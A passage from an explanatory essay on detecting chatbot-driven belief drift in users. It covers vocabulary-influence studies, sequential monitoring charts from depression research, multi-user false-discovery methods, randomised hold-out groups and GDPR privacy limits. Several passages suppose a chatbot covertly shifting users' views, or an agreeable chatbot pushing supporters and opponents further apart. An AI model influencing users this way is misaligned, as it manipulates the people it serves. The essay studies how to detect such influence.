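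Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why diversity fell. Another event close to a switch could have altered the trend, or the mix of users could have changed. A fall in diversity also wouldn't be the same as drift. If every user became slightly more supportive of assisted dying, their views would have drifted but would be just as diverse as before.

In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months in 2024. Individuals changed little. Their messages became 6–10% more complex, for example, while changes across the whole population were about three times as large, mainly because newcomers used the chatbot differently. Hicke and Tomlinson measured habits of use, not beliefs, and their averages could hide people who changed in opposite directions. They also warn that WildChat's users are unusual,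 since they resemble Copilot's heaviest users and many of the conversations are automated requests.

The strongest evidence of a change dated to an AI release is about vocabulary. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, searched transcripts of 824,634 largely unscripted podcast episodes for words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve". For each word, they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words that followed the same trend for six years before ChatGPT's release. The mix's trend after the release estimates how often people would have used the word without ChatGPT.

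In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" was about 44% above this estimate 13 to 18 months after the release. Yakura's team ran the same procedure on 100 comparison words, and none departed as sharply from its own synthetic control. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common.

Yakura and colleagues also tested other possible dates for the change. They found no general rise at 28 earlier dates, which supports a link to ChatGPT. They found the strongest change when they tested September 2023, ten months after the release. Gradual adoption could explain the gap, but the method can't date the change to a particular month.

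In a smaller study with a simpler method, *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) compared 22.1 million words of podcast conversation from before and after 2022. Words associated with AI became about 23% more common overall, while the frequency of their synonyms barely changed. But many of these words were already spreading before ChatGPT, and "align" may have risen because people were discussing how to align AI with human values. Anderson and colleagues say that proving a causal link would require following speakers over time and recording their exposure to AI. A synthetic control helps account for existing trends, but not for a new event that affects only some words.

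Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment with 496 people, using a chatbot that randomly used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After a three-minute distraction, participants used the chatbot's word in 58% of their descriptions of new pictures and the alternative in 23%. Only 3% of participants noticed a pattern in the chatbot's wording. The result strengthens the earlier concern that a rater could mistake Marta's borrowed vocabulary for a change of mind.

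The rise in "delve" later reversed. In the last six months of data, the word's use in science and technology podcasts was 15% below the estimate, after newer GPT models had stopped using it so often and the public had come to see it as a sign of AI writing. A comparison of only the first and last months would have missed the rise.

### What a monitor would need from the logs

A monitor needs a long record from each person. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) assembled such records from WildChat by grouping sessions that shared an anonymised IP address. This identifies people unreliably, because several users can share an address and one user can have several. Even among users with at least 10 sessions, the median user had 14, less than half of Marta's 30-conversation baseline.

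Zhu and colleagues found that most users settle into a few ways of phrasing requests within about five sessions, and start to experiment again when they switch from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. A monitor should therefore probably leave a user's first few sessions out of the baseline. It should also record every change of model, because a switch could alter a user's wording while the operator is looking for a change in beliefs.

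None of the datasets combines long individual records with repeated scores of the same belief:

| Study | Can it follow one person? | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| *Who's in Charge?* | No | Risk of distortion in a conversation |
| Mehta and colleagues | Yes, but only 19 people with delusional episodes | Delusional statements |
| Qiu and colleagues | Roughly, by IP address | Diversity of ideas |
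| Zhu and colleagues | Roughly, by IP address | Phrasing of requests |
| Hicke and Tomlinson | Yes, for up to six months | Habits of use |
| Yakura and colleagues | No | Words used in podcasts |

A useful dataset would score each user's position on the same questions for a year or more, starting before they had used the chatbot much. It would include many people whose beliefs stayed the same, so researchers could measure false alarms. Occasional surveys would show whether the scores track what users believe, and randomly assigning users to different chatbots would help separate the chatbot's influence from other influences.

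AI companies are best placed to collect this data, but they may not keep conversations for long enough, and privacy law may restrict how they link them. They could store only the scores and delete the text. Mehta and colleagues fitted their model to yes-or-no labels alone, and they suggest that this could reduce the exposure of private text. But a company couldn't then rescore old conversations after updating its rating model. Before deleting a user's most recent conversations, it could score them with both the old and new versions, which would show whether the update had raised or lowered all scores by a similar amount. If the new version ranked the conversations differently, though, the company would have to start a new baseline, and the monitor could miss any drift that had already happened.

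## What monitoring individual patients has shown

Psychologists already collect months of answers to the same question from one person, which chat logs lack. In the main test of a sequential monitor on such records, an EWMA chart flagged 15 of 22 people whose depression returned and 5 of 19 who stayed well. This is the closest working precedent for a belief-drift monitor, and it suggests that a four-week personal baseline can be enough to catch a real change. But the test counted only rises in one symptom, and it would have flagged nearly everyone if it had also counted falls.

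The patients are also easier to monitor than Marta. They consent and answer a set question several times a day, so nobody has to infer their state from a conversation. No adversary is trying to keep their scores below the alarm limit. Even so, *Statistical process control for real-time monitoring in clinical psychology* (2026) describes these methods as new to the field.

### Forty-one people coming off antidepressants

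In *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence*, Smit and Snippe (2023) studied people who had recovered from depression and were stopping their medication. Five times a day for four months, participants rated the statement "I feel restless" on their phones. Restlessness is a symptom of anxiety, which often rises before depression returns. The researchers averaged each day's ratings and used the first 28 days as each person's baseline. Their EWMA gave each new day a weight of 0.1, and they reported a mean time to false alarm of 318 days.

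The definition of relapse did not depend on the restlessness ratings. The person's score on a weekly depression questionnaire had to rise by at least 8.5 points, more than measurement error would explain. The rise also had to last three weeks or lead to a change in treatment or a halt in tapering. Three raters then had to agree, from interviews, messages and diary entries, that the person had become meaningfully worse.

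Of the 15 correct alarms, 14 came before the relapse and 10 came at least a month before. These lead times somewhat overstate how early the alarms come. Eight of the 22 people relapsed after the daily ratings had ended, so any alarm for them had to come before the relapse. Smit and Snippe also excluded anyone with less than six weeks of ratings before the relapse, which removed the fastest cases. They ran the charts on data from a study with another purpose, so the results don't show whether patients or doctors could have used the alarms to prevent a relapse.

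Results had looked even better in an earlier pilot with seven people, where the chart flagged both people who relapsed, more than two months beforehand, and none of the five who didn't. But the researchers chose to track restlessness partly because those two people said they had noticed it before their relapse. Five people are also too few to show that false alarms are rare. If each had a 25% chance of a false alarm, there would still be none about a quarter of the time.

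The larger study is better evidence because the researchers chose the symptom and registered their analysis plan in advance. Their only later change was to the alarm limits. Smit and Snippe explain that the plan had set these incorrectly for daily averages, and that the uncorrected limits would have caught fewer relapses and raised fewer false alarms.

Later papers are not all independent evidence. *Monitoring emotional intensity and variability to forecast depression recurrence in real time* (2024) also reports on 41 people with 22 relapses, and they are probably the same people. *Recurrence of depression can be foreseen by monitoring mental states* (2023) found that the results held up under different EWMA settings but not with fewer ratings per day. That is a bad sign for Marta's monitor, which gets one score every three days.

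### Did the false alarms match the setting?

If false alarms arrive at a constant rate, the chance of at least one within t days is

1 − e^(−t/318)

Participants had about 90 days of monitoring after the baseline, which gives 25%. The chart flagged 26% of those who stayed well.

This match is partly luck. With only 19 people, any true rate between about 9% and 51% would fit the result. The 25% figure may also be wrong for rises alone. Schreuder, Schat and Ceulemans (2026), in *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context*, use the same EWMA weight with an upper limit of 2.40 standard deviations of the running average, and expect one false rise every 370 days. Smit and Snippe's wider limit of 2.56 should make false rises even rarer. Their figure of 318 days therefore probably includes false alarms in both directions. If so, only about 13% of stable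 people should have shown a false rise.

Smit and Snippe also report how many people showed a significant fall in restlessness. The two directions together look much worse:

| First 28 days compared with later | Relapsed | Stayed well |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in restlessness | 15 | 5 |
| Fall in restlessness | 7 | 11 |
| Neither | 0 | 3 |

A chart that raised an alarm for changes in either direction would have flagged 16 of the 19 people who stayed well (84%), although its setting implied a rate of about 25%.

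Smit and Snippe suggest that many of the falls come from a known bias, in which people report more negative feelings at the start of a study than they do later. That would make the baseline too high. Random error in the baseline probably contributed too, because a 28-day average has a standard error of about 0.19 standard deviations and the alarm limit was only 0.59 standard deviations from the baseline. Some of the changes may also have been real. People coming off medication can become calmer or more restless without becoming depressed, so an alarm can correctly detect a change even when no relapse follows.

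Marta's monitor has to detect shifts in both directions, because a chatbot could change her beliefs either way. Her baseline could have a similar bias if it included her first few sessions. An operator should therefore test the monitor on people whose beliefs have stayed stable and measure how often it flags them, instead of relying on the calculated false-alarm rate.

### From three months to several years

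A setting that works for three months of monitoring produces too many false alarms over longer periods. With a mean time to false alarm of 318 days, a stable person has a 68% chance of a false alarm within a year and 90% within two. Keeping the yearly chance to 5% would require a mean time of about 7,100 days, or more than 19 years. By the continuous formulas used earlier, an ideal CUSUM on daily scores would then take 46 days to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, instead of the 23 days at the original setting.

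Smit and Snippe could use a lower setting because their participants were at high risk for a limited time. More than half relapsed, so 75% of the people with alarms had already relapsed or later did. If only one user in 20 were drifting and the monitor were equally accurate, about 12% of the users it flagged would be drifting.

Smit, Schat and Ceulemans (2022), in *The Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Procedure for Detecting Changes*, recommend choosing the average number of scores between false alarms according to how burdensome an alarm is to check. With daily scores, the traditional value of 370 means roughly one false alarm per person per year. That might be acceptable if the check is a short message asking how someone feels, but it would be excessive if each alarm led a stranger to read a user's private conversations.

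### Allowing for bad days and weekends

People feel worse after a bad day, and unless a chart adjusts for this, the effect becomes part of the noise. Schreuder and colleagues tested two ways to account for context. The first uses separate baselines for four kinds of day, depending on whether something bad happened and whether it was a weekend. The second predicts each day's mood from the same two facts and monitors the difference between the prediction and the actual score.

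In the simulations, bad events happened on a fifth or a third of days and raised negative mood by between 0.5 and 1.5 standard deviations. When context had strong effects, separate baselines detected a real change up to 16 observations sooner than the ordinary chart, and the prediction method detected it up to 13 sooner. Neither method made false alarms rarer, since the first false alarm came after just over 370 observations on average with or without adjusting for context.

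False alarms stayed the same because bad days already add to the spread of the baseline scores, which widens the ordinary chart's alarm limits. Taking out the bad days makes a real shift easier to detect against the remaining variation. With the largest event and weekend effects in the simulations, the scores vary about 26% more than without them, so a shift of 0.5 standard deviations is only 0.4 on the ordinary chart.

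The adjustment can backfire when the record of events is wrong, because a bad day that nobody recorded, for example, looks like an unexplained change in mood. When Schreuder and colleagues randomly changed 10%, 20% or 30% of the event labels, false alarms came sooner as the errors increased.

They also reanalysed eight months of ratings from one man who relapsed while coming off antidepressants. For 10 of his 12 negative states, all three methods raised an alarm at roughly the same time. The method with separate baselines detected a rise in suspicion 25 days earlier than the ordinary chart and was the only one to detect a rise in loneliness, but both alarms were brief.

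For Marta, context might include a parliamentary debate or a relative's illness. An operator could record the debate from public sources but would often have to learn about the illness from her conversations. The operator would also have to exclude events that the chatbot caused. If the chatbot recommended an upsetting article about assisted dying and the monitor counted reading it as context, the adjustment would remove some of the influence that the monitor should detect.

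### Phone location in bipolar disorder

Monitoring would tire patients less if their phones could replace the questions. In *Predicting Affective Episodes in Bipolar Disorder Using Statistical Process Control Analysis*, Guth, Bittendorf and colleagues (2026) tried this with 10,213 days of location data from 28 people. A psychologist interviewed the participants every two weeks and identified 26 depressive and 20 manic or hypomanic episodes. EWMA charts tracked how many places each person visited per day, how often they moved between places and how long they typically stayed. The researchers set the mean time to false alarm at 180 days.

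They wanted a chart that detected at least half of the episodes and left at least 95% of healthy days unflagged. None did, even with settings optimized on the same data. The abstract instead gives 70% for both figures, and no measure reached that either.

The 95% target is less strict than it looks beside the 74% of stable people whom Smit and Snippe's chart correctly left unflagged, because the first figure is a share of days and the second is a share of people. Guth and colleagues' target allows false alarms on 5% of healthy days, which is one or two a month. Smit and Snippe followed people for about three months and counted a stable person as a false positive if the chart flagged even one day. A developer could make a belief monitor look better by reporting the share of conversations without an alarm, when users would care about how often they get one.

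Guth and colleagues also describe an earlier analysis of the same dataset, in which people's own mood ratings identified current episodes better than phone data did. This adds to the case for asking Marta what she thinks. Predicting future episodes remained difficult with either kind of data. Personal alarm limits did no better than standard clinical cut-offs, so a personal baseline isn't always an advantage.

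### Scoring late alarms

The eRisk shared tasks, in which teams test their systems on the same data, have weighed accuracy against delay to compare monitors since 2017. In the depression task, a system reads a Reddit user's discussions in order. After each one, it either raises an alert, which it can't withdraw, or waits.

One of the task's measures, ERDE50, assigns each user a cost and averages the costs. As Chiu (2026), in *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2*, sets out, missing a depressed user costs 1 and a false alarm costs about 0.13, so one miss counts as much as nearly eight false alarms. A correct alert after k discussions costs

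1 − 1/(1 + e^(k−50))

Parapar, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025*, criticise ERDE because this cost rises so abruptly and because the final score is hard to interpret. Systems that flagged everyone in 2025 scored 0.10, for example, and one that found only 1% of the depressed users scored 0.11. The best scored 0.03. The organisers therefore also report a latency-weighted F score. It starts with F1, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of depressed users found, and multiplies it by a speed factor. Speed is 1 minus the median of this penalty over the correct alerts:

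2/(1 + e^(−0.0078(k−1))) − 1

The table shows how the two measures treat a correct alert:

| Discussions read before the alert | ERDE50 cost | Latency penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 45 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 55 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| 84 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

The last row shows the delay of the chart that did best in the earlier comparison for Marta's slow drift. Under ERDE50, that alarm would score no better than a miss, although it might come in time to help her. The smoother penalty suits slow drift better, but an operator would still need to decide how much harm each month of delay does.

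In 2025, the best system had an F1 of 0.85 on a test of 102 depressed users and 807 others, with a median alert after eight discussions. In 2026, the best F1 was 0.83, with a median alert in the ninth round. These results look far better than any in the patient studies, but they come from a different task. Depressed users in the 2025 data had almost 400 discussions each, spread over more than four years on average. A system that raises an alert after eight of them is recognising how a depressed person writes, and has hardly any baseline from which to detect a change. The task also measures delay from the first discussion, whereas a drift monitor should measure it from the change point.

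The errors are still relevant to monitoring beliefs. In Chiu's validation data, nine users without a depression label received probabilities above 0.97 in every version of the system. They wrote with empathy about depression, discussing other people's experiences or their own past. A belief monitor could mistake Marta's sympathetic account of someone else's choice for her own opinion. Chiu's system waited for three confident results in a row to avoid reacting to a single emotional post. Waiting doesn't help when the system misreads someone the same way each time, and it only reduced false alarms from 17 to 16.

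### What carries over to beliefs

The patient studies show that an ordinary EWMA chart can pick up changes in one person's self-reports without data from anyone else. They also show that how early it does so depends heavily on which question is tracked. In the man whose data Schreuder and colleagues reanalysed, ratings of restlessness crossed their limit on day 51, more than two months before he relapsed around day 127. Smit and colleagues report that his ratings of feeling down stayed mostly above their limit only after day 139. Nobody has identified an equivalent early sign for beliefs. Growing certainty or less interest in counterarguments might be one, but researchers would have to test whether either comes before a lasting change of view.

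His early alarm came nine days after he started reducing his medication, so the chart may have detected a direct effect of the drug change instead of an approaching depression.

The biggest difference is that researchers can check a depression alarm against a relapse, though the check is imperfect. Guth and colleagues defined the warning period as the two weeks before an episode, without testing whether patients had early symptoms then. Some patients describe switching into an episode overnight, which would leave a monitor nothing to detect beforehand.

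Researchers have not agreed on an outcome for beliefs. They could adapt Smit and Snippe's three-part definition by requiring a change larger than measurement error, evidence that it lasted, and agreement among raters who don't know whether the monitor raised an alarm. If all the change between PUPPET's two ratings were measurement error, one person's answer to a single question would have to move by about 44 points out of 100 to meet the first requirement at the usual 5% level. Averaging the answers to four questions with independent errors would reduce this to 22 points.

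The third requirement is harder to adapt because clinicians and patients agree that a relapse is bad, whereas a lasting change of opinion may be an improvement. Raters would need to judge separately whether Marta's view had changed and whether the chatbot had misled her.

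## Monitoring many users at once: false alarms, pooling and randomised comparison

A chatbot service that monitored each user separately would mostly flag people whose beliefs had not changed. Pooling the scores of thousands of users can reveal shifts far too small to detect in one person. Randomly assigning users to different chatbots can show whether the chatbot caused those shifts. Neither method can show whether a particular user was affected. The methods come largely from sensor networks and commercial website testing, and nobody appears to have published a test of them on users' beliefs over many months.

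### False alarms at scale

Suppose a service scores 100 million users every day, and each user's monitor raises a false alarm on average once every γ days, where γ is 3,650 (ten years). If the monitors restart after each alarm, each one's false-alarm rate is 1/γ, as Xie and colleagues note. The service would then flag about 27,000 stable users a day. At 20 minutes per case, it would need about 1,100 full-time reviewers.

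Over a year, this comes to 10 million false alarms. If one user in 1,000 starts to drift during the year and the monitors catch 70% of them, the service also raises 70,000 correct alarms, so fewer than 1% of all alarms are correct. The monitors for depression did far better because more than half of the patients relapsed.

For half of the alarms to be correct, each user's false alarms would have to come about 1,400 years apart. By the continuous formulas used earlier, an ideal CUSUM would then take 81 days instead of 41 to detect a shift of half a standard deviation. For a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, it would take 3.8 years instead of 14 months, so it would no longer catch most of these users within the year.

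A second check reduces false alarms with smaller drawbacks than a stricter threshold. Suppose the service asks each flagged user a survey question, and the answers seem to confirm drift for 80% of the drifting users and 5% of the stable ones. That leaves 56,000 correct alarms and 500,000 false ones, so about 10% are correct. Another check with the same error rates would raise this to 64%, but only if its errors were unrelated to the survey's. Both checks could easily flag someone who isn't drifting but whose answers fluctuate a lot.

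### Limiting the share of false discoveries

Statisticians testing many hypotheses at once often control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged cases that are false alarms. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that controlling this rate conflicts with the usual way of designing a change monitor. Even if no user ever drifts, a monitor with a finite γ will eventually flag someone. If the operator reports at that moment, every reported discovery is false, however long the alarm took to arrive.

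*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) reviews methods that control the rate no matter when users start to drift. These methods raise their thresholds over time, so they are slow to detect a user who starts to drift in the third year. Bayesian methods avoid this problem, but they require advance knowledge of how often users start to drift.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose a compromise that divides the permitted error by the expected monitoring time. An operator who will accept a 5% false discovery rate over 400 observations sets a level α of 0.05/400. Each of the K users has a Shiryaev-Roberts statistic, which measures the evidence that their scores have changed. At each step, the method ranks the users by this statistic and flags the top r if the lowest of them has reached at least

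K / (αr)

The e-d-BH method is named after the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure it adapts. With 100 users, it flags one user alone only if that user's value reaches 800,000, but if ten users all reach 80,000, it flags all ten.

They tested it on 100 simulated streams, some of which shifted by half a standard deviation after 100 observations. The table gives the average number of observations until each method had flagged 80% of the shifted streams. The Bonferroni version uses the 800,000 threshold for every stream.

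| Method | Chance of any false alarm in 400 observations if nothing shifts | Delay, 10 streams shift | Delay, 50 streams shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction for the number of streams | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| e-d-BH | 3% | 85 | 77 |
| Bonferroni | 3% | 104 | 112 |

They also tested an older method that keeps the false discovery rate at 5% on any date chosen in advance. When the simulated operator instead reported at the first alarm, the result was a false report in 91% of the runs in which nothing had shifted. This matters for a belief monitor because its operator would probably want to act on an alarm when it arrives.

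The e-d-BH threshold depends on the share of users who are drifting, so it works well for a large service. Suppose a service has 100 million users, one in 1,000 of them shifts by half a standard deviation, and a 5% limit applies over a year of daily scores. The first-order formula gives detection delays of about 71 days with no correction for the number of users, 126 with e-d-BH and 218 with Bonferroni. The formula overstates all three delays, but it shows how they compare.

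A discovery here is "true" if the user's scores really changed, whatever the cause. If a parliamentary debate changes Marta's mind, flagging her counts as a true discovery, even though the chatbot didn't cause the change.

### Pooling small shifts

Identifying which users have been affected is harder than detecting that something has changed. Dandapanthula and Ramdas show that when users' scores are independent, evidence about other users can't by itself justify flagging a particular user. But an operator who only wants to know whether a new chatbot version has shifted its users' beliefs or values can pool the evidence from all of them.

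Suppose a new version shifts every user by 0.02 standard deviations. An ideal monitor tracking a single user, with γ = 1,000 days, would take about 680 days to detect this sub-threshold shift. The average of 10,000 independent scores has a standard deviation of 0.01, so the same shift moves the daily average by two of its standard deviations. A CUSUM on the average would detect it in three or four days.

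Pooling data from 10,000 users also makes the largest constant shift that a covert adversary could hide 100 times smaller. The adversary's obvious response is to influence only a few of those users.

These figures hold only if users' scores are independent, and news can move them together. Suppose each day's news shifts everyone's score by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across days. The daily average then has a standard deviation of 0.051, so the 0.02 shift is only 0.39 standard deviations and takes about six weeks to detect instead of a few days. Adding users barely helps, because even the average of 100 million people contains the full news effect. Xie and colleagues add that people in social networks influence one another, which creates further dependence.

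Worse, some news has a lasting effect. If a well-publicised court case increases support for assisted dying by 0.02 standard deviations, the pooled monitor will raise the same alarm as it would if the chatbot had caused the shift.

### Shifts that the average misses

An agreeable chatbot might raise the scores of supporters of assisted dying by 0.2 standard deviations and lower those of opponents by 0.2. If the two groups are equally large, the average stays the same, but the variance of the scores, measured against each user's own baseline, rises from 1 to 1.04. With 10,000 users, that rise is nearly three times the usual day-to-day fluctuation in the variance, so monitoring the variance would detect it quickly.

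The method is much weaker for small shifts, because the extra variance grows with the square of the shift. If users move by 0.02 in opposite directions, the service needs about 50 million users to get as clear a daily signal as the pooled average gave with 10,000 users moving in the same direction.

An analyst who suspects agreeableness can do better by reversing the sign of the opponents' scores before averaging, so that movement away from neutral counts as positive for everyone. The analyst still needs a comparison group to account for regression to the mean.

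Monitoring the average also fails when only a few users shift. If ten users in 10,000 shift by half a standard deviation, the average moves by 0.0005 standard deviations, and a CUSUM on the average would take about 430 days to detect the change at γ = 1,000.

*Higher-criticism for sparse multi-stream change-point detection* (Gong, Kipnis and Xie, 2024) uses a test designed for this case. Each user's monitor produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if nothing has changed. Among 10,000 stable users, about ten should have a p-value below 0.001 on any given day. If 40 do, the excess is 30, and dividing by the typical fluctuation of about 6.3 gives 4.8. The method repeats this calculation for many cut-offs and raises an alarm if the largest result is high enough. It also lists the users with the smallest p-values as possible cases of drift.

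Gong and colleagues derive a minimum delay before which any method that combines such p-values is no better than guessing. Their result is for very large numbers of streams, but applying it roughly to the ten users in 10,000 gives a minimum delay of 19 observations, a large improvement on the average.

Another option is to discount weak evidence from each user before adding it up. In a mixture method that Halme and Koivunen describe, the analyst assumes that each stream has a probability p of being affected, and a stream with log-likelihood evidence E contributes

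log(1 − p + p × e^E)

With p = 0.1, evidence of 1 counts as 0.16, while evidence of 6 counts as 3.7. This stops thousands of unaffected users from masking a few affected ones. In simulations with 100 streams, Halme and Koivunen found that methods of this type detected the change fastest when one stream had changed, while a method suited to widespread small changes became more competitive as more streams changed. They suggest running one of each, which makes sense for monitoring beliefs because nobody knows whether chatbot influence is widespread or concentrated.

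### Comparing randomly assigned groups

None of these tests can distinguish drift caused by the chatbot from drift caused by the news. The operator can separate the two by randomly assigning some users to a hold-out group that keeps the old chatbot while the rest get the new one. Both groups live through the same court cases and elections, so subtracting one group's average from the other's removes whatever affects them equally.

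Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version makes users more supportive of assisted dying. Each week, 3,600 users enter the experiment, and a random half get the new version. Three months later, an analyst subtracts each user's baseline average from their average score over the latest month. These changes might have a standard deviation of 0.6 between users, partly from noisy scores but mostly because people change their minds for other reasons. The difference in average change between the two groups has a standard error of 0.02 each week. If the new version raises support by 0.02, a single week's result isn't enough to detect it.

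The analyst therefore uses an anytime-valid test, whose measure of evidence starts at 1. Each week, they divide the difference between the groups by 0.02 to get z and multiply the measure by

e^(z − 0.5)

This is the likelihood ratio for a true difference of 0.02 against no difference. The table shows six invented weeks.

| Week | Difference between groups | Multiplier | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
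| 1 | 0.03 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 1.6 | 12.2 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 2.7 | 33.1 |

In the sixth week, the evidence passes 20, the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate, and the analyst can stop. If the real difference is 0.02, the test takes about seven weeks on average, plus the three-month wait for the first results, and requires about 25,000 users.

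Scoring these users more often would not help much, because most of the variation comes from real changes of mind. The analyst should also count each user only once, because treating a year of Marta's daily scores as 365 independent results would make one change of mind look like a great deal of evidence.

The analyst will usually also want to know how large the effect is. A confidence sequence gives a continuously updated range of plausible values, with a 95% chance that every range in the sequence contains the true value. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) shows how to build ranges that narrow almost as fast as ordinary confidence intervals. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) adapts the idea to experiments that follow the same units over time. Adobe already uses confidence sequences in a commercial service, which Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues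 evaluated on thousands of real experiments in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023).

The experiment also has to run for long enough. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) cites a multi-year experiment at the music service Pandora, where the effects of changing the number of adverts could more than double between the second month and the end of the first year. Effects can also shrink. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) describes an experiment that randomised about 1.3 million users of WeChat's search function, in which the benefit of a new feature settled at a slightly lower level over time. WeChat Search ran only two long-term tests of a single feature during the study period, including this one, because such tests are expensive.

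### What a hold-out group can't show

The experiment estimates an average effect and can't identify the people whose support changed. If the new version raises support by 0.02 on average, Marta's support may have changed by 0.5 or not at all, and we can't tell which from her own record.

A comparison between two chatbots also misses any influence they share. If both make users 0.3 standard deviations more supportive, the difference between them is zero. To detect the shared influence, the operator needs a third group that uses no chatbot, or at least doesn't discuss the topic with one. *DeliberationBench* (2026) included a control condition partly because six of its twelve topics were about how people interact with AI chatbots, and merely talking to one might change someone's views on those.

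Researchers have randomised exposure to chatbots in short experiments. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) randomly assigned people to a placebo or to a persuasive conversation of up to 500 seconds with a model from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI. Keeping people away from chatbots for a year would be much harder, because anyone denied one chatbot could open another. A more realistic design would offer a random half of new users a reward for waiting six months before they start, although some would ignore the offer, which would shrink the measured difference between the groups.

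Users in the two groups also talk to each other. If Marta gets the new version and persuades her brother, who has the old one, the difference between the groups understates the chatbot's influence. The operator could reduce this error by assigning whole households or towns to the same version, but it would then need more users.

### Who would run the monitor

The developer is best placed to run this monitoring because it has the conversations, knows when the model changed and can assign versions at random. But an alarm could delay a product or provide evidence for a lawsuit, so the developer has a reason to choose a high threshold or drop an awkward question. The scores would also be valuable for advertising, since they show which users change their minds easily. Fixing the questions and thresholds in advance and lodging them with a third party would make it harder for the developer to weaken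 the monitoring, but would not limit the use of the scores for advertising.

An outside auditor has less to lose from an alarm but needs access to the data, which European law may now provide. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission made ChatGPT the first AI chatbot in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, and OpenAI had until the end of November to comply (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The obligations include risk assessments, independent audits and data access, but they apply to ChatGPT's search function (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). They may therefore not cover a conversation about assisted dying that involves no search.

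The audited company also pays for its audits under the Act, which gives an auditor who wants repeat business a reason to be lenient. A government agency wouldn't have that incentive, but governments have their own interest in knowing what citizens think about subjects such as assisted dying or the government itself.

A monitor on Marta's own device would keep her scores private. It could follow her across several chatbots, and she could decide what to do about an alarm. But it would have no hold-out group, and it couldn't pool her scores with other people's without sharing data. If the device's maker also sells an AI assistant, it would gain from alarms about a rival's chatbot and lose from alarms about its own. Marta has a conflict of interest too, because if a chatbot has won her over, she may take the alarm as an insult and turn the monitor off.

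### The surveillance objection

A belief monitor creates the kind of record that privacy law is meant to prevent. Marta's chat history already contains her views on assisted dying, but someone would have to read it to find them. With a table of scores, anyone with access can list every user who supports legalisation, or everyone whose support is weakening. A hacker, someone with a court order or a new owner of the company could use that table in ways Marta never imagined. Such misuse could easily do more harm than a drift of 0.02 standard deviations.

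Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits the processing of personal data that reveal political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or research with legal safeguards. Scores that a language model infers from conversations seem clearly covered, since their purpose is to reveal beliefs.

Recent attempts to loosen the rules have made little progress. In November 2025, the European Commission dropped a draft change to the treatment of sensitive data from its proposed GDPR amendments (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*). The law firm Legance (2026) described the wider proposal to revise the GDPR as in stalemate in May 2026. One part of the proposal would allow "incidental or residual" processing of sensitive data in AI systems, and data protection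 authorities asked for clearer limits on it (*Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*). A belief monitor would be unlikely to qualify, because it processes beliefs deliberately.

The rules on AI bias are a closer comparison. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reports that a provisional EU deal would let companies process sensitive data to detect and correct bias only where strictly necessary. Lawmakers thus accept that finding some harms requires sensitive data, but they haven't applied this reasoning to belief drift.

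The simplest reply to the objection is to ask users for consent. A pooled monitor doesn't need everyone, and if 2% of 100 million users agree, it has two million. Randomly assigning those users still gives a fair comparison, although the result may not apply to people who refused, since they could be more or less easily influenced. Consent works less well for individual monitoring, because the people at greatest risk may be the least likely to agree.

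A service can also limit itself to group averages and never flag individuals. It still has to process each person's beliefs to calculate an average, so Article 9 still applies. Averages can also reveal individual scores. If the service publishes one average for 10,000 users and another for the same users without Marta, anyone can work out her score from the two.

### The price of privacy

Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding random noise. Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Sequential Change Detection with Differential Privacy*, apply it to the CUSUM by adding noise to the sum at every step and to the alarm threshold. Changing any one score can then alter the probability of an alarm at a given moment by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. For large γ, the worst-case average delay is at most about

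log γ / (D × min(ε/2Δ, 1))

where D is the average evidence per score after the change, as before, and Δ is the most that one score can alter the evidence. If ε is at least 2Δ, privacy costs nothing to first order. Below that, the limit on the delay grows by a factor of 2Δ/ε.

A normally distributed score has no maximum, so Xie and Zhang replace Δ with a cut-off that the evidence seldom exceeds and accept a slightly weaker guarantee. In their examples, the cut-off is 2.21 for a shift of half a standard deviation and 0.40 for a shift of a tenth. With ε = 1, the limit on the delay is 4.4 times as long as it would be without privacy for the larger shift, and unchanged for the smaller one. Privacy adds less delay for small shifts because each score carries little evidence.

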